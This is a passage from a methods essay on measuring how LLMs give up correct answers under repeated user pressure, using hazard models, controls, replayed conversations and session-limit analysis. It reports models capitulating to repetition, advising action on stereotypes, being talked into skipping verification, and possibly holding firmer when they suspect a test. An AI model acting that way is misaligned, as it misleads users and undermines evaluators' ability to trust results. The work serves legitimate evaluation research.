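The next step is to write down what counts as failure. SPINE used a strict definition, and a looser one would have given very different results. Claude Sonnet 5 survived all 25 turns on 26 of the false presuppositions, but in every one of those conversations its position either dropped sharply or stayed weak for two turns in a row. On the stereotype questions, 16 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 38 surviving conversations included advice to act on the stereotype. A tester who cares about safety should count such advice as a failure.

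The tester can apply both a strict and a loose failure criterion to the same transcripts, because a conversation that continues until the strict failure also contains any earlier loose failure. Each criterion then gives its own curve.

The test uses 100 questions that the model answers correctly. For each question, the tester saves one correct opening answer and reuses it at the start of every conversation on that question. The tester runs all 100 questions at every pressure level. Careful engineers similarly test the same number of specimens from each batch of metal at each stress, so that a weak batch can't make one stress look more damaging than it is.

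The tester needs to calibrate the pressure messages on other questions, for instance by measuring how far each one shifts the log-odds of a changed answer. This can take hundreds of replies per message. Suppose 5% of answers change after a neutral message and 12% after a polite doubt, a shift of 0.95. With 400 replies to each message, the 95% interval for the shift runs from about 0.4 to 1.5. With 100 replies to each, the interval would include zero. The tester calibrates a few dozen candidates and picks five with clearly different shifts. Within 25 repetitions, the strongest should make most conversations fail and the weakest should make few fail.

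In each conversation, the user then sends the same message 25 times. Simple repetition can be effective, even though it sounds artificial. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), eight models adopted a wrong answer in 15.0% of cases when users just repeated it, compared with 12.9% for fallacious arguments and 13.2% for emotional ones. A tester who worries about exact repetition could rerun one level with paraphrases. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) includes a check of this kind, with each repeated assertion of a wrong answer worded differently.

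In a sixth set of conversations, the control, the user asks for the answer again 25 times without expressing doubt. The neutral message needs to be chosen carefully, since *BeliefScope* reports that the estimated effect of pressure changed when the experimenters replaced their usual reference condition with an inert one. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* suggests a further control, in which the text asserts that the answer is an option that doesn't exist, such as "(E)" when the choices are A to D. If the model still becomes less reliable, the cause can't be attraction to a particular wrong answer.

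A test with five pressure levels and a control, 100 conversations for each, and up to 25 replies per conversation produces at most 15,000 replies. The actual number will be lower because a conversation ends when the model fails. The tester keeps every run-out in the data and saves every transcript for the later tests.

### When the model leaves the conversation

A metal specimen either breaks or stays on the machine, but a model can also refuse to continue. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with users who asked for harmless help and became more abusive over five turns. No model ended a conversation unconditionally in the first three turns. By the fifth, the models had done so in 62 of 384 conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended 24 of its 48 conversations this way, while four models never did.

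A model that leaves the conversation on turn 5 has not abandoned its answer, but it might have done so by turn 25 if it had stayed. The tester should therefore treat the conversation as a run-out after five repetitions and report separately how often this happened. The usual calculation assumes that conversations that stop early would have failed at the same rate as the others if they had continued. That assumption may be wrong, because a model might leave just when it was about to give in.

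Whether a model leaves a conversation may also depend on how the pressure develops. Models left 11 of 96 conversations when the abuse escalated and 1 of 64 when the user stayed merely frustrated, counting only the tasks both conditions shared. Guey and colleagues don't treat this difference as causal, because the conditions also differed in wording and number of runs.

### Fitting the hazard model

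Every reply supplies one line of data, with the question, the pressure level, the repetition and whether the model failed. A discrete-time hazard model then estimates the hazard h at each repetition:

log[h / (1 − h)] = bₛ + dₛ × (t − 1) + cᵢ

The term bₛ is the log-odds of failure at the first repetition of level s, on a typical question. The term dₛ is the change in the log-odds with each further repetition, and its sign shows whether the hazard rises or falls. The term cᵢ describes how easily the model gives in on question i. A run-out contributes 25 lines without a failure.

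Each level needs its own d. The formula that Bogdanov and colleagues used adds a fixed amount for each strength of desire, the same at every step, so the log-odds must rise or fall in parallel at all strengths. If mild pressure made a model firmer while strong pressure wore it down, this formula would hide both the difference and the level at which the effect reverses. Li and colleagues found a related problem in their data, where the effects of changes between user messages on the hazard varied over the conversation.

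The log-odds of the hazard may not follow a straight line either. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, 84.0% of the wrong answers that models held at the end first appeared after the user's first push, 9.3% after the second and 6.6% after the third. If about 14% of conversations ended with the wrong answer, the hazard dropped from roughly 12% at the first push to 1% at the third. This estimate leaves out models that gave in and then recovered. The formula should therefore have a separate term for the first repetition. Otherwise, the early drop could produce a negative d even if the hazard stayed constant afterwards.

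The hazard can take other shapes. The eight models in the reward game had hazards that were nearly flat, high only at the start, or high both early and late. A tester can check for these patterns by replacing the straight line with a separate term for each block of five repetitions.

It is much harder to establish that some conversations would never fail. Suppose that 20 of 100 conversations fail by repetition 25. A constant hazard of 0.9% per repetition would explain this, but so would a mixture in which 72% of conversations never fail and the rest have a hazard of 5%.

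| | Constant hazard of 0.9% | 72% never fail, 5% hazard for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in repetitions 1–12 | 10 | 13 |
| Failures in repetitions 13–25 | 10 | 7 |
| Total by repetition 100 | 59 | 28 |

With only 20 failures, chance could easily turn a 10–10 split into 13–7, so the test couldn't distinguish the two explanations. Yet one predicts twice as many failures as the other by repetition 100. The tester should publish both fits and make no claim beyond repetition 25.

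### Which failure curves 100 questions can support

The tester can use the fitted hazards to draw curves showing how many repetitions it takes for 1%, 10% and 50% of conversations to fail at each level. The 50% curve is the most reliable. When 50 of 100 conversations have failed, the 95% interval for the true share runs from 40% to 60%. But it covers only levels where at least half the conversations fail before the test stops. In SPINE, GPT-5.6 Terra reached that point between turns 10 and 15 on false presuppositions but never reached it on stereotypes.

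The 10% curve is less precise, since ten failures in 100 conversations are consistent with a true failure rate of 5% to 18%. It is still useful, and it reaches milder levels of pressure than the 50% curve.

A hundred questions are too few to estimate a 1% curve. When the first of 100 conversations fails, the true share of failed conversations could be anywhere from 0.03% to 3.6%. If the true share by repetition 25 is 1%, there is a 37% chance of seeing no failures. The fitted model will produce a 1% curve anyway, but its position will depend on the assumed spread of difficulty among questions, as the lower tail does for metals. To see about ten failures at that rate, the tester would need 1,000 conversations at a single level, or up to 25,000 replies. Even then, the interval for the true share would run from 0.5% to 1.8%.

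If there is money for extra conversations, most of it should go to the mild levels. If a strong message makes 80 conversations fail, that is already plenty of data for estimating its hazard, but two failures from a mild message are very little to go on.

### Tests that metal does not allow

A tester can measure the hazard at a given turn directly by saving the conversation there and generating many replies from that point. For example, if a tester generates 200 replies to the tenth challenge in one conversation and 20 fail, the hazard at that point is about 10%, with a 95% interval of 6% to 15%. An ordinary test would produce only one reply there.

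The tester can save the same conversation at repetitions 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 and sample many replies from each point to see whether the hazard really changes. Sorting can't distort the result, because the tester compares each question with itself across repetitions. Twenty questions, with five saved points each and 100 replies per point, would require 10,000 replies.

If a conversation fails before repetition 20, the tester can go back one turn, randomly choose one of the replies that held, and continue from there. Multiplying the shares of replies that held at each turn gives an estimate of the survival curve for that question. Several runs per question are better than one, because a single run might contain unusually firm replies.

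Huang and Zhang have shown that replaying saved text works on a large scale, though each of their replays contained only one pressure message. Replaying is harder with models that keep a hidden record of their reasoning, because a copied conversation is in the same state only if the copy includes that record. Huang and Zhang attached GPT-6 Astra's encrypted record to each of its replays.

Saved conversations also make it easy to swap the order of two pressures. In one version the user sends a mild message ten times and then a strong one ten times, and in the other the strong message comes first. The damage sum predicts the same share of failures for both orders. With 100 conversations in each order, the test would detect a difference between 50% and 70% about 84% of the time, but a difference between 50% and 60% only about 30% of the time.

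One result hints that earlier messages can matter a great deal. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Claude Sonnet 5 endorsed a user's personal choice on turn 3 in 72% of cases when the user had been in despair throughout, but in only 30% when the user had been joyful until turn 3 and then turned to despair. Because a personal choice may have no correct answer, this shows that the conversation's history affected the reply, not that it affected the rate of failure.

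To test for recovery, the tester inserts five neutral turns after the tenth challenge and then resumes the challenges. If the hazard at the next challenge has returned to its level at repetition 1, the pause has undone the effect of the earlier pressure. If it matches the hazard at repetition 11 of a conversation without a break, the pause made no difference. The neutral turns should be about a different topic, because asking the model to restate its answer might itself strengthen the model's position.

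The last of these tests removes the first ten exchanges and sends the eleventh challenge alone. If the hazard falls back to its value on repetition 1, the deleted text caused the rise. The tester can then find which part mattered, for example by keeping the user's objections but replacing the model's hesitant replies with firm ones. Replacing all ten exchanges with harmless text of the same length would show whether length alone has an effect.

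Huang and Zhang edited conversations in this way on a small scale, replacing a model's earlier answer with either a bare verdict or a verdict and its reasons. Across nine models, including the reasons reduced the effect of a user's contrary opinion by about three percentage points. Filler text of the same length, which claimed careful thought but gave no argument, produced much of the same reduction. Text presented as a model's earlier answer can therefore affect how the model responds to pressure even when it contains no real argument.

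### Errors that grow with the number of turns

A test without failures is easy to overinterpret. If none of 300 conversations fails, the true failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. But that bound applies only to the pressure level and number of repetitions in the test. Suppose the true failure rate by repetition 25 is 0.5% and the hazard doubles every five repetitions. A test of 300 conversations that stopped at repetition 25 would have a 22% chance of finding no failures, but about 15% of conversations would fail by repetition 50.

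The 300 conversations also have to be about 300 different questions for the bound to apply to questions in general. A hundred questions with three conversations each provide less evidence, because a model that answers a question firmly once will probably do so the next two times. If the three conversations always agree, the test provides only as much evidence as 100 conversations, and the bound rises to 3%.

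Judging errors accumulate over a conversation, which single-turn tests don't show. If a judge wrongly reports a failure on 1% of replies, it will end 22% of conversations by turn 25 even if the model never fails (1 − 0.99²⁵ = 0.22). Missed failures usually do less harm, because a model that has given up its position often fails again on the next turn, when the judge can catch it.

The results for GPT-5.6 Terra show how much this can matter. The judge reported no failures in the first five turns of the model's 100 stereotype conversations (500 replies), so its false-alarm rate on those replies was probably below 0.6%. A rate of 0.6% would still produce about 14 false failures by turn 25, compared with the 20 failures the judge reported. The human check makes such a high rate unlikely. The annotator reviewed 50 replies to stereotype questions, 25 of which the judge had marked as collapses,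 and disagreed with the judge on five. Even if all five disagreements were false alarms, 20 of the 25 collapses were real.

One way to reduce false alarms is to use several judges. Guey and colleagues had three models judge every reply and took the majority view. If each judge had a false-alarm rate of 1% and their errors were independent, the majority would wrongly end only 0.7% of conversations by turn 25. In practice, an ambiguous reply may mislead all three, so people should still read a sample of the reported failures. False alarms should also appear in the control conversations, so the tester can use those to roughly estimate how common they are.

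Some tasks hardly need a judge. In one part of *Correction or Manipulation?*, the model acts as a customer-service agent that may change an email address only after the system reports a valid verification. If a user persuades it to make the change without verification, the record of its actions shows the failure. The task also includes verified users, for whom the change is correct, so a model can't do well by refusing everyone.

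The proposed test uses fixed messages because a simulated user's persuasiveness can drift. A tester who prefers a simulated user can check for drift by taking the messages it wrote on turns 5 and 20 and sending each as the first challenge in a new conversation. If the turn-5 messages change 15% of answers and the turn-20 messages change 5%, the simulated user has become less persuasive.

Some systems drop or summarize old messages when a conversation gets long. The hazard could then stop rising at turn 15, for example, because the model no longer receives the earliest objections. This plateau would look like a limit on accumulation, but the turn where it starts would depend on the length of the messages. A tester can detect this by checking whether the text the model receives grows on every turn.

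A model might also recognize that it is being tested and hold its position more firmly than it would with a real user. Suppose this happens in 30% of conversations and the model never fails in those, but has a hazard of 10% per turn in the rest. After 25 turns, 35% of conversations would still be intact and the curve would be almost flat, so a tester could wrongly conclude that about a third of conversations with real users would never fail. Tang and colleagues did not tell their models about an evaluation, but a model may still suspect one when a user sends the same sentence 25 times. A tester could look for references to testing in the model's visible reasoning and repeat part of the experiment with the openings of real conversations.

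### From a curve to a session limit

Microsoft and OpenAI have both described problems with long conversations, but their statements didn't include such a curve or any failure rates by turn. In February 2023, Microsoft limited its new Bing chatbot to five turns per session, explaining that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. It began raising the limit within days. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training could degrade in long ones.

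A developer could choose a tolerable share of failures and use a pressure-life curve to find how many repetitions would produce it at the pressure level users are likely to apply. For a user like the one in SPINE, limiting conversations to five turns would have prevented all 20 of GPT-5.6 Terra's reported failures on stereotype questions. But Claude Sonnet 5 had failed on 39 of 97 false presuppositions by turn 5. For that kind of question, any limit short enough to help would make the chatbot nearly useless, so the developer would have to improve the model instead.

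A limit also does little against a user who starts again. Whether a new conversation helps depends on how the hazard changes. The next table compares one conversation of 25 repetitions with five conversations of five repetitions each, for three invented models.

| Hazard | At least one failure in one long conversation | At least one failure in five short ones |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 2% | 40% | 40% |
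| Rising from 0.1% to 62% | 99% | 6% |
| 12% at first, then 1% | 31% | 57% |

Fresh conversations help the model whose hazard rises, because each one returns it to its strongest state, but they hurt the model that is most vulnerable to the first push, because the user gets five first pushes instead of one. The pattern in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* resembles the last row, so a developer shouldn't assume that resetting the conversation is always safer.

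Topol suggests choosing models by the shape of their hazard. A model with a rising hazard may be a poor choice for a long-running assistant, and one with a high but rapidly falling hazard may suit brief, monitored interactions. The first suggestion is sound if the hazard is measured over continued conversations, but Topol measured it over separate attempts. The second is doubtful because a high early hazard means most failures happen in those brief interactions.

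Developers can also end a conversation based on its content rather than its length. Guey and colleagues mention deployed systems that can already end a narrow class of abusive conversations. A developer with a pressure-life curve could do something similar for persistent pressure, for instance by starting a fresh context after the fifth objection to the same answer. The new context would have to leave out the earlier argument, because a summary that included a concession the model had made would carry the damage into the next conversation.
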